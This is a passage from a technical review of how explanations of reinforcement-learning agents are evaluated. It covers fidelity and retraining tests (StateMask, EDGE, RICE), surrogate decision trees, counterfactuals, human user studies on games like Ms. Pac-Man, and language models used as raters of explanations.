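Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two methods based on the agent's own estimates. "Highest value" picks the states with the highest state value, and LazyMDP picks those with the largest gap between the best and average Q-values. In each cell below, the first number is the change in the agent's winning rate, in percentage points, when it acts at random in 10% of steps. The second is the change after retraining from the critical steps.

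| Game | EDGE | Highest value | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 / +1.13 | −0.4 / +0.53 | −36.2 / +1.47 | −84.9 / +1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 / +0.07 | −14.8 / +1.07 | −28.9 / +0.12 | −35.9 / +2.42 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 / +2.00 | −26.3 / +1.47 | −22.6 / +1.33 | −35.4 / +2.40 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 / 0.00 | −18.6 / +0.13 | −25.2 / +0.20 | −29.9 / +0.47 |

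StateMask ranks first in every comparison. The poor result of "highest value" in Pong is unsurprising, since a state can have a high value just because almost any action there would turn out well.

However, StateMask has an advantage in the first test because it finds critical steps by randomising actions and the test scores them the same way, whereas EDGE learns only from recorded play. Occlusion Sensitivity, which used black patches, similarly did well on a test with black pixels. The table also has no row for randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear whether EDGE's 2.6 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a wrestling-like game between two simulated figures, are better than chance. The RICE study added this control, and StateMask beat it in all eight tasks.

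Cheng and colleagues also showed videos with marked steps to 41 people and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. This tests plausibility rather than fidelity. StateMask got 71% of the votes for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one.

### Does retraining from those moments help?

If an explanation finds the moments where an agent goes wrong, extra practice there should improve the agent. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost game ten times, with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. They stored any actions that led to a win in a table for the agent to consult later. For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues resumed ordinary training from the critical steps.

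Damage and improvement ought to rank the methods alike if both measure fidelity. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published numbers, gives a mixed answer:

| Study | Game | Methods | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | Pong | 5 | 0.10 |
| EDGE | You-Shall-Not-Pass | 5 | 0.40 |
| EDGE | Kick-And-Defend | 5 | −0.10 |
| StateMask | Pong | 4 | 0.80 |
| StateMask | You-Shall-Not-Pass | 4 | 0.80 |
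| StateMask | Connect 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| StateMask | DouDizhu | 4 | 1.00 |

With four methods, two unrelated rankings have a one-in-six chance of a rank correlation of 0.8 or more, so a single high value means little, but four in a row are hard to attribute to chance. The EDGE numbers are probably noisier, because its repairs depend on what ten random tries find. In Pong, three of the five methods made the agent worse. None of the repairs in these seven comparisons raised a winning rate by as much as three percentage points.

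The score depends as much on the retraining method as on the explanation. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE's explanations added 2.91 points in 2021, when they were used with the table of stored actions, but only 0.07 points in 2023, when they were used to resume training.

RICE has the cleanest test of this kind. It retrains the agent by starting some runs from states that the explanation identifies as critical and the rest from the usual starting point, and it gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To isolate the explanation's contribution, Cheng and colleagues repeated the retraining with states drawn at random from the agent's play. The last column below is the gain with random states divided by the gain with RICE's states.

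| Task | Before | Random states | RICE's states | Share of gain without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.4 | 3649.0 | 3663.9 | 86% |
| Walker2d | 3768.8 | 3969.6 | 3982.8 | 94% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.1 | 2132.0 | 2138.9 | 94% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.56 | 33% |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.02 | none (a loss) |
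| Driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 17.03 | 21% |
| Evading a malware detector | 42.2% | 48.6% | 57.5% | 42% |

In the first four tasks, which use simulated robots, nearly all of the improvement came from the retraining. Without the random control, that improvement would have seemed to come from the explanation. In the other four tasks, the explanation seems to have made a difference, although the malware results vary a lot between runs (48.6 ± 7.6 against 57.5 ± 8.7).

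Retraining an agent with a good explanation can even lower its reward. When Cheng and colleagues gave RICE's explanations to StateMask's retraining procedure, which starts only from critical states, the driving agent's reward fell from 10.30 to 7.62. A case study on malware suggests that an agent retrained this way learns to handle the critical states and little else. The agent evaded the detector in 50.8% of runs that began at a critical state, but in only 36.2% of ordinary runs, compared with 38.8% after continued training without any explanation.

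A lack of improvement does not refute an explanation either. Cheng and colleagues point out that a state can be critical even though the agent already takes the best action there, so more practice would not help. They left three games out of the retraining test for StateMask because the agents were already nearly optimal.

### Improvement as evidence in language models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. In training from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When the language model gives a bad answer, the method looks for the human choices that led to it.

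The reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers. The method represents each human choice as the preferred answer's list minus the rejected answer's. It selects the choices closest to the bad answer's list, one at a time, until a weighted average of them matches that list or comes as close as the data allow. It then makes the reward model unlearn these choices and retrains the language model on the prompts where it failed.

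On those prompts, the new answers beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the model, the task and the judge. Liu and colleagues say this shows that the explanation has high fidelity.

The inference has a gap because only the new model has had extra training on exactly these prompts. A control that unlearned the same number of randomly selected choices would show how much of the improvement depends on finding the right ones, and RICE's robot tasks show how large that difference can be. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that several weighted averages may match the same answer. They take the closest, but a human choice can resemble a bad answer without causing it. A direct test would be to delete the selected choices, repeat the whole training, and see whether the bad answer disappears. Liu and colleagues reject this as a method of repair because it is expensive and could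 harm other answers, but it would be worth doing as a check on a small model.

### Trees that imitate the agent

Researchers usually judge a surrogate tree or program by the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent (action agreement), the reward it collects when it plays by itself (return), and the number of questions or rules a person has to read (size).

A tree that agrees with the policy on 95% of steps can perform well or badly, depending on which steps they differ on. Over an episode of 200 steps, the tree picks a different action about 10 times. In Cart Pole, this can be harmless if all ten differences occur while the pole is upright and either push will do. But suppose 10 of the 200 steps are dangerous, so that one wrong push topples the pole. If the tree's errors are spread evenly over all steps, it survives an episode with a probability of 0.95^10, or about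 0.60. If the errors cluster on the dangerous steps, it fails almost every time.

The tree's errors could realistically cluster in dangerous states. A good agent rarely enters these states, so a tree trained to match as many actions as possible gains little from matching the agent's actions there.

Agreement scores should also be compared with a baseline. A rule that always does nothing matches XRL-Bench's Flappy Bird agent 91% of the time, so a tree with 95% agreement improves on that rule by only 4 of a possible 9 percentage points.

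The choice of states also matters. *ReShap* records 1,000 episodes of the agent's play and fits its surrogates to every state in them. But after one wrong action, a surrogate may enter a state that the agent never visits, where it has no recorded action to learn from. Letting the surrogate play reveals such failures, so its return is worth reporting too.

The return can't replace agreement with the agent, though. A tree might balance the pole at the left end of the track while the agent balances it in the middle. Both would collect the full reward, but the tree would describe the agent wrongly. If a tree plays better than a faulty agent, it has probably left out the fault, which may be what a developer wanted to see. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) complain in *Fidelity-induced Interpretable Policy Extraction For Reinforcement Learning* that simple policies extracted from agents are often inconsistent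 with the agents' behaviour.

Making a tree smaller tends to worsen both other scores, because more levels usually allow closer imitation. A tree with four levels of questions has at most 16 endings, and one with ten levels has up to 1,024. A person can still follow one decision through ten questions but can't check a thousand rules. A fair comparison therefore needs trees of equal size, or a curve of agreement against size.

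Even a small decision tree can be unreadable if its inputs have no clear meaning. In *ReShap*, the surrogates for Atari games work with 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A tree might test whether the seventh number exceeds 0.3, which means nothing to a person who doesn't know what that number stands for. *ReShap* found that decision trees generally did better than logistic and linear regression, with linear regression weakest in most settings. The comparison is useful because all three learned from the same agents and recordings, but it doesn't show which of them a person could understand.

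### Four demands on a counterfactual

Common criteria for a counterfactual explanation are validity (the action changes), closeness (the new state is near the old one), sparsity (few features change) and realism (the new state could occur in the game).

The invented cart agent used earlier to compare AIM and PGI shows how these conflict. It pushes right whenever 2 × angle + tipping rate is above zero. In the original state, the position is 2, the speed 1, the angle 1 and the tipping rate −1, so the sum is 1 and the agent pushes right. Suppose that only the last of these four proposals is a state that the agent has actually visited:

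| Position, speed, angle, tipping rate | Action | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.6, −1 | Right | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0.45, −1 | Left | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0.56, −1.22 | Left | 0.49 | 2 |
| 2.3, 0.8, 0.3, −1.4 | Left | 0.88 | 4 |

The first proposal is the closest, but it is invalid. The third is closer than the second, but it changes two features instead of one. The fourth is certainly realistic, but it is the furthest away and changes every feature, so it gives little idea of which difference mattered. The ranking also depends on the units. If the tester measured the angle in degrees instead of radians, changes to the angle would count 57 times as much in the distance.

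A counterfactual can also concern the whole policy. Rachum and colleagues describe COUNTERPOL, a method that Deshmukh and colleagues published in 2023, which looks for the smallest change to a policy that would reach a chosen total reward. It limits the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. For one state, this is

D = the sum over actions of p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

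If the cart agent pushes right with probability 0.75 and the new policy does so with probability 0.5, D is 0.75 × log(1.5) + 0.25 × log(0.5), or about 0.13. When D is averaged over many states, a drastic change in one rare state hardly affects the result. Two policies can therefore have a low average D and still act differently at the moment that decides the game.

### Scores in the papers of 2026

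New methods are still evaluated with scores suited to their own output. *CausalXRL* (2026) turns an agent's behaviour into graphs of cause and effect, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* extracts logical rules.

| Paper | Scores | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *ReShap* | Agreement, return, people's predictions of the agent's action, ratings of trust | Cart Pole, two Atari games and a physics-based game |
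| *CausalXRL* | Fidelity, efficiency in learning the causal structure, expert opinion | Benchmark environments and the strategy game MicroRTS |
| *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* | Activation rate, feature coverage, syntactic and semantic distance | A road intersection, warehouse robots and a game with an adversary |

*ReShap* and the logic paper share no tasks, and neither uses MicroRTS, the game in *CausalXRL*'s expert study. Its participants found the graphs useful for inspecting strategies, but that finding can't be compared with *ReShap*'s agreement scores.

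The activation rate grades an explanation by measuring how well its rules match what the agent does. Feature coverage only describes the rules, by measuring how large a part each feature plays in them. Syntactic distance compares how two sets of rules are written, and semantic distance compares what they mean. For example, "push right if the pole leans right" and "push right unless the pole is upright or leans left" are written differently but mean the same. The distances are useful for following an agent through training or comparing two agents, but they don't measure whether either set of rules is a good explanation.

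### Giving every method the same behaviour to explain

Rachum and colleagues propose to fix what the methods explain before anyone compares the results. They define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to a policy π, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. Their examples share one form:

m(π) = the average, over a fixed set of observations, of some function of the policy's output

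One of their cases concerns warehouse robots that "play chicken", driving at each other at high speed and turning away at the last moment. A tester could collect 1,000 situations in which another robot is approaching and define m as the average probability that the policy speeds up in them. If m is 0.6, the tester can replace the vague question of why the robots are reckless with the question of why m is as high as 0.6.

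Rachum and colleagues work out how to adapt three very different methods to address the same question. Data attribution would identify the training records that raised m, a Shapley method would divide m among the input features, and COUNTERPOL would find the smallest policy change that lowers m. They haven't implemented these adaptations, but they provide HighJax, a driving simulator in which researchers can define and measure such behaviours.

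The measure takes little computation because it requires only the policy's outputs, not new episodes. If the tester chooses a suitable function, it also varies smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient-based methods can use it. But it covers only a fixed set of observations, so a retrained robot might behave well in all 1,000 situations and start racing in others that the tester never collected. Complex environments will also have several reasonable measures of the same behaviour, and an explanation of one may not fit another.

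Sharing a target doesn't by itself give explanations a common score. One could try to create one by acting on each explanation and measuring how far m falls. Suppose that deleting the 1,000 training records named by data attribution and retraining lowers m from 0.6 to 0.4, while hiding the input named by the Shapley method lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3. The second drop is larger, but nobody can say whether deleting 1,000 records is a bigger or smaller intervention than hiding one input, so the drops don't show which explanation is better. The remaining option is the user studies that Rachum and colleagues recommend.

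### Why the scores don't add up to one ranking

Most of the scores don't apply to most methods. For example, a list of critical steps can't be scored on action agreement, and a decision tree can't be scored on distance from the original state. Counting missing scores as zero would penalize a method for not producing a kind of explanation it was never meant to produce.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help much either. A tester can convert reward, agreement and distance to a scale from 0 to 1, but must then decide how much reward to give up for one fewer question in a tree. A person checking a medical policy by hand and an engineer looking for a crash would choose different amounts, and so would rank the methods differently.

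Combining scores can mislead even when every method has all of them. Guo and colleagues tested five methods on Kick-And-Defend, a game in which one simulated figure shoots at a goal and another guards it. A method based on attention came second at finding steps where random actions hurt the agent, which lost 41.2 points, but last at repair, with a gain of 0.57 points. Rationale Net, a method that learns to select the important part of an episode, came last at finding harmful steps, with a loss of 7.1 points, but tied for first at repair, with a gain of 1.21. Their average ranks are 3.5 and 3.25, so a combined table would show two nearly equal, mediocre methods, although the attention method is much better for finding where an agent is vulnerable and Rationale Net for choosing where it should practise.

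## Do explanations help people predict an agent's behaviour and goals?

Researchers can compare a decision tree with a video by showing people one or the other and asking the same question about the agent, whereas no fidelity score covers both. If the question has a right answer, the result doesn't depend on how much people liked the explanation. Several groups have run such comparisons since 2019, and in most of them at least one explanation helped. However, each question favours some kinds of explanation, much as black or random fill favoured some saliency maps.

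### Six ways to test people

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their objective tasks with a small game in which the agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

| Task | Question in the example | Effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the soldier go north or attack? | Rules out explanations that state the action |
| Goal | Does the soldier want to protect the farmer, kill skeletons or die? | Rules out explanations that describe the whole goal |
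| Sub-goal | Is the soldier heading for the nearest bridge? | Allows explanations that state the next action or the final goal |
| Change of state | Which change would make the soldier act differently? | Rules out most counterfactual explanations and favours decision trees |
| Time taken | How long does each answer take? | Favours short explanations |
| Team performance | How well does a human farmer do alongside the soldier? | Rules out nothing, but favours advice |

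Next-action questions are easy to set up if the agent has only a few actions, but in a game of several thousand steps, correctly predicting one step reveals little about the strategy. Goal questions cover the whole game, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal. Sub-goals have no agreed definition, so somebody has to label the right answers by hand, which brings back the problems of human labels. Decision trees work well for questions about changes of state because people can follow the altered state through the branches themselves.

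Response time is easy to record but very noisy, and a person who ignores the explanation may well answer fastest. Teams can also do well without any explanation. Puri and colleagues tested team performance by giving chess puzzles to club players.

Predicting an agent's actions correctly doesn't prove that a person understands it. Rachum and colleagues point out that these tests equate understanding with the ability to predict outputs. For example, someone who believes the cart agent reacts to the pole's angle, when it reacts only to the tipping rate, will still predict most of its pushes correctly. The quiz can expose this mistake only if it includes states in which the pole leans one way while rotating the other way.

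### What is Ms. Pac-Man trying to do?

Towers and colleagues used goal questions to compare four explanation methods. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. The first agent earned a point for every dot it ate, and the second earned a point for every energy pill and every ghost. The third earned half a point for each step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for each step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. Towers and colleagues included this last goal because developers also need to recognise agents that pursue something no human player would.

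They chose 20 game situations and used all four methods to explain each agent's behaviour in each one. They recruited 100 people online, who each answered four questions per method by choosing among the four goals, giving 400 answers per method.

| Method | What people saw | Accuracy | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 |
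| Reward forecast (TRD Summarisation) | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next-action description | A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| SARFA | A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 5 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and about 5 people in 100 would get at least three answers right by luck. Only the video helped people do clearly better than guessing for every goal. Their accuracy with it was highest for the agent that hunts energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and lowest for the one that eats dots (40.5%), which they often mistook for the first. That mistake is easy to make because Ms. Pac-Man eats dots on the way to any other target.

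The reward forecast came second mostly because of one goal. People's accuracy was 50.5% for the agent whose goal was to die, but averaged only about 30% for the other three. Only the dying agent receives negative rewards, so a minus sign in the forecast identifies it. People made poor use of this clue. With the whole forecast, they achieved 34.9% accuracy overall. Someone who looked only at the sign would always recognise the dying agent and otherwise guess among three goals, for an accuracy of ¼ × 100% + ¾ × 33% = 50%.

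The next-action sentence seemed to help people identify the surviving agent's goal, which they did 46.5% of the time, but this is probably mostly because they tended to guess "survive". They gave that answer in 144 of 400 cases and answered "eat energy pills and ghosts" in only 59. If they had chosen "survive" equally often for every agent, they would have been right about the surviving agent 36% of the time.

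With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map works only if the things people consider important for a goal are also important to the network. A ghost can also be bright on the map either because the agent is chasing it or because the agent is avoiding it. The low score doesn't show that the maps were false. SARFA did well in the chess study, where knowing which pieces matter helps a player find the move, but knowing what influences Ms. Pac-Man's next step doesn't reveal the agent's goal.

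The two best methods came from earlier work by Towers. Both describe the agent's future, which gives them an advantage on a question about goals, while the other two explain only the next action. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, but a quiz about the next action could easily have produced a different ranking.

Nobody in the study answered without an explanation, although Gyevnar and Towers had recommended such a condition. This matters less than it might seem for the overall percentages, because each situation appeared equally often with each agent, so people who saw only the game screen would average 25% correct whatever they guessed. The next-action sentence also comes close to the minimal baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest. A randomly chosen clip of the same agent would have been a more useful control, because the best-performing explanation is a recording of the agent at play,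 and perhaps any recording would have worked as well.

Towers and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. Participants answered only four questions per method, which produced little data on each person, and there were no attention checks once the questions had started. The agents also made some poor moves, which may have hidden their goals.

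### Confident answers and correct answers

Participants also said how confident they were in each answer and rated how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. The accuracy figures below for confident answers were calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Answers given confidently or very confidently | Accuracy of those answers | Understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
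| Dataset similarity | 271 of 400 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 180 of 400 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next-action description | 220 of 400 | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 188 of 400 | 24% | 3.23 |

Across the four methods, people were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers and got 38% of those right, compared with 31% of the rest. Almost all of this small difference comes from the video. With the other three methods, people got 29% of their confident answers right and 28% of the rest, so their confidence was almost no indication of whether they had understood those explanations.

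Someone choosing a method by its rating for understanding would rank the next-action sentence almost as high as the video and the reward forecast last, although the forecast came second in accuracy. This is probably because the ratings partly reflect how easy an explanation is to read. It is easy to understand that Ms. Pac-Man will go left, but she might do so for any of the four goals. Understanding the forecast requires some idea of what a reward is and how agents add rewards up over time.

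The total time a person took was also only weakly correlated with their accuracy (0.325), so time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people.

### Reward bars and questions about rewards

Reward decomposition has one of the better records in user studies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 124 people without AI training. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points, and they predicted each choice before seeing it. One group got no explanation, and the others got saliency maps, reward bars or both. The reward bars had separate entries for outcomes such as destroying an enemy fort and damaging a friendly one.

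At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and Anderson and colleagues scored the descriptions. People who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. Reward bars seemed to contribute more. For example, only eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent expected these penalties because it had sometimes hit friendly forts at random during training.

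The predictions didn't show the same advantage. No group improved during the session, and the best explanation varied from one decision to the next. On four decisions, at least 75% of people without an explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. On others, such as when the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Showing both explanations would therefore have come out ahead in a benchmark based on the descriptions, but there would have been no clear winner in one based on the same people's predictions.

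Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained driving agents and Pac-Man agents with different priorities. They showed participants pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and asked which one the agent prioritised or whether it gave both equal priority. (Towers and colleagues describe the task as choosing the better of two agents, which doesn't match the original paper.) Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both the driving study (127 participants) and the Pac-Man study (159 participants).

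This is good evidence that people can read reward bars, but the test favours the method because the bars carry the same labels as the possible answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, the right answers were also based partly on the Q-values that the bars display. The size of each reward wasn't enough to determine what an agent preferred, since the maze contains far more dots than ghosts, so Septon and colleagues watched each agent's actions and Q-values over several games.

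The task was still difficult when two rewards were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Here are the shares of people who recognised its preference:

| Moments shown | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| Chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

People without reward bars did worse than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. People with reward bars saw still images while the others watched short videos, so the difference in accuracy combines the effect of adding the bars with the effect of removing the motion.

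### The choice of moments

An explanation of single decisions can only be as informative as the decisions it covers. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) compared the effect of choosing which decisions to show with the effect of adding saliency maps. They showed 133 people five clips of each of three Pac-Man agents. The clips were chosen either at random or by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, and were shown with or without saliency maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation.

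Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, a task where random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Clips | Score for objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
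| Random with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. With random clips, adding the maps halved the score for objects on one task but raised the share of people who chose the better agent on the other. Huber and colleagues found that neither improvement from the maps was statistically significant. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, one agent's attention was spread over the whole screen because it hadn't learned what to look at, but some people admired it because it seemed to consider more information.

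The score for objects could penalise accurate maps. Two of the researchers wrote the answer key, partly from the rewards they had given the agents. For instance, they assumed that power pills matter most to an agent rewarded only for eating them. But Huber and colleagues admit that the agents may not look at their goals as a person would, and their maps suggest that the agents didn't. If so, a map that correctly showed the agent watching the area around Pac-Man would lead people away from the expected answer.

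Septon and colleagues later confirmed the benefit of HIGHLIGHTS for Pac-Man, but not for driving. They suggest that behaviour in the driving game varies too little for the choice of moments to matter much. Even in Pac-Man, HIGHLIGHTS added no significant improvement overall once people had reward bars.

### Counterfactual pictures

Pictures showing what would have changed an agent's action may also help people learn its strategy. For *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to redraw a Pac-Man screen so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, removing a ghost might make the agent take the shortest route to a pill, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

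They compared these pictures with those of an older method, called CSE, and with a group that saw only the original screens. Participants again had to identify the object that mattered most to each of three agents:

| Group | People analysed | Average score out of 3 | Pictures that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 | – |
| CSE | 28 | 1.18 | 20–28% |
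| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 | 46–59% |

GANterfactual-RL significantly improved people's scores, even though its pictures failed to produce the intended action about half the time. The group shown CSE pictures also scored somewhat higher than the group without counterfactuals, although Huber and colleagues had expected these pictures to mislead people because they were so often invalid. A picture may draw attention to the right object even when the agent wouldn't react to it as claimed, so a good score on this quiz doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true.

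The groups may also have differed in how attentive their participants were. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded some, including those who had never looked at the counterfactuals. The group without counterfactuals had no such check and no exclusions, while seven people were excluded from the GANterfactual-RL group. If inattentive people score badly, removing them only from a group that saw counterfactuals makes the explanations look better.

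Knowing the strategies better didn't help people choose an agent for a job. All three groups did about equally well at picking the agent that would survive longer or score more points. Choosing correctly also required knowledge of the game. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for an average of 6,490 steps and scored 944 points, while the one that hunted them survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036 points, although many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

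Huber and colleagues compare their result with those of the two earlier Pac-Man studies, reporting 37% of the possible points for saliency maps, 50% for counterfactuals and 60% for reward bars. (A score of 1.65 out of 3 is actually 55%.) These figures don't support a ranking of the methods, because the studies used different agents, questions and scoring rules. Guessing would score about 33% in the reward-bar study, whereas people without counterfactuals scored 27% in the counterfactual study.

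### Are two explanations better than one?

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed the alternative to a decision as a short film. Their method, COViz, makes a driving agent take its second-best action, lets it continue by its own policy for several steps, and displays the result beside what the agent really did. To find the most instructive moments, it compares the state values V at the end of the two paths:

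importance = |V(end of chosen path) − V(end of alternative path)|

If the agent expects 40 more points at the end of the chosen path and 25 at the end of the other, the importance is 15. A small difference means the two choices led to about equally good situations, so the viewer would learn little from the comparison.

In both of their studies, Amitai and colleagues asked participants to rank agents' preferences and found that they did better with COViz and reward bars together than with either alone. The two complement each other because the bars show what the agent expected to gain, while COViz shows what would have happened if it had acted differently. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to reward bars only changes which moments the bars describe, which may be why Septon and colleagues found little benefit in that combination.

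More information can also overwhelm people. In the strategy game, people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars made the worst predictions on three of the 14 decisions, while those who saw no explanation made the best. On one of these decisions, people could predict correctly by assuming the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, but those with both explanations tried to take everything into account. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request, which would help people who need them without burdening those who don't.

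### What ratings are good for

Towers and colleagues say that the earlier studies by Septon and Huber also found little or no correlation between ratings and accuracy. The results in the original papers are more mixed. In the study of video clips, HIGHLIGHTS raised both the score for objects and satisfaction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that people made better predictions about teams of agents with the new explanations than with a baseline, and also rated the new explanations higher. Septon and colleagues, however, found that reward bars improved accuracy without a matching rise in satisfaction.

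The satisfaction ratings for counterfactual pictures were misleading. People who saw the CSE pictures scored higher on the quiz than those who saw no counterfactuals, but their average satisfaction was lower, at 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.77. From the ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that the pictures did harm. Ratings agree with performance in some studies and contradict it in others, so researchers cannot rely on them without also measuring performance.

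Ratings are still worth collecting because, as Gyevnar and Towers note, they help show whether people would adopt an explanation. Comments can also reveal problems that are easy to fix, such as the visual artefacts that several participants in the counterfactual study complained about. The questions need careful design, though, because answers can depend on the wording and on who takes part.

Confidence ratings can also help show whether people know when their predictions are right, which accuracy scores alone can't. Gyevnar and Towers warn that a person with a firm false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people with the video were right in 57% of their confident answers and 46% of the others, so acting only when they felt sure would have helped somewhat. With the next-action sentence, the figures were 28% and 30%,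 so it would not have helped.

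## Can a language model replace human judges?

User studies are slow and expensive, while a language model could answer hundreds of questions about an agent in minutes. Researchers have tried language models as raters, which score an explanation on qualities such as clarity or fidelity, and as predictors, which use the explanation to predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

The cart agent described earlier reacts only to how fast the pole tips. A rater might still give the top rating to the false explanation that it pushed right because the pole was leaning right. Given that explanation, a predictor would infer that the agent pushes left when the pole leans left. Researchers can test this by making the pole lean left, keeping the tipping rate the same, and running the agent, which would still push right. They can therefore check a prediction against the agent's behavior, but they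 can usually check a rating only against other ratings.

### Ratings that agree with people

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate explanations of classifiers on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness. The model rates them in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.693 with human ratings.

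This shows that a language model can reproduce people's opinions fairly well, but not that the opinions are right. In one example, the model is given a classifier's prediction that a tumour is benign and a SHAP ranking with the tumour's radius and texture at the top. It rates the explanation 3 out of 7 for faithfulness. The prompt doesn't show whether the classifier relied on those two features, so a person couldn't have known either. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues don't regard the ratings as a direct substitute for human assessments.

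In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested raters on explanations of agents' actions. Seven language models explained single actions in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Each basic prompt contained the state, the action, a description of the game mechanics, and feature attributions from Integrated Gradients. Experts then gave each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points for soundness (whether it correctly describes the physics and how the action helps the agent) and for fidelity (whether it mentions the features with the highest attributions).

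The quality of the explanations varied widely. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness in Lunar Lander, while o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, scored the maximum of 2.00. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved from 0.48 to 1.90 after training on 500 examples.

Both scores have weaknesses, whether a person or a language model assigns them. The fidelity score measures agreement with Integrated Gradients, so an explanation that repeats an error in the attributions gets full marks. The soundness score assumes that the action serves the agent's goal, so an accurate explanation of behavior that doesn't serve that goal could get zero.

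Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) then marked 198 of the Lunar Lander explanations by majority vote. These are the results for soundness, with the 25 worked out from a published percentage:

| Experts' mark | Explanations | Same mark from the language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 25 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 148 | 125 |

The language models matched the experts on 151 explanations, or 76%. Giving every explanation a 2 would have matched them on 148, or 75%. That shortcut would never catch a bad explanation, though, while the language models caught about two-thirds of them. Weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. (The abstract gives a higher value, 0.77, which doesn't match the table.)

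Belouadah and colleagues found two main reasons for the errors on explanations that deserved a 1. The language models sometimes treated synonyms as contradictions, for example when an explanation used "corrects" for a tilt and the game description used "counteracts". They also gave full marks to fluent explanations that were only partly right. The synonym errors largely disappeared when the same model family wrote and rated the explanations. A benchmark with a single rater could therefore favour explanations from that rater's own family only because it recognises their wording.

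### CRAFTER-XAI-Bench

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model mainly as a predictor. Its benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, is built on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to eat and sleep.

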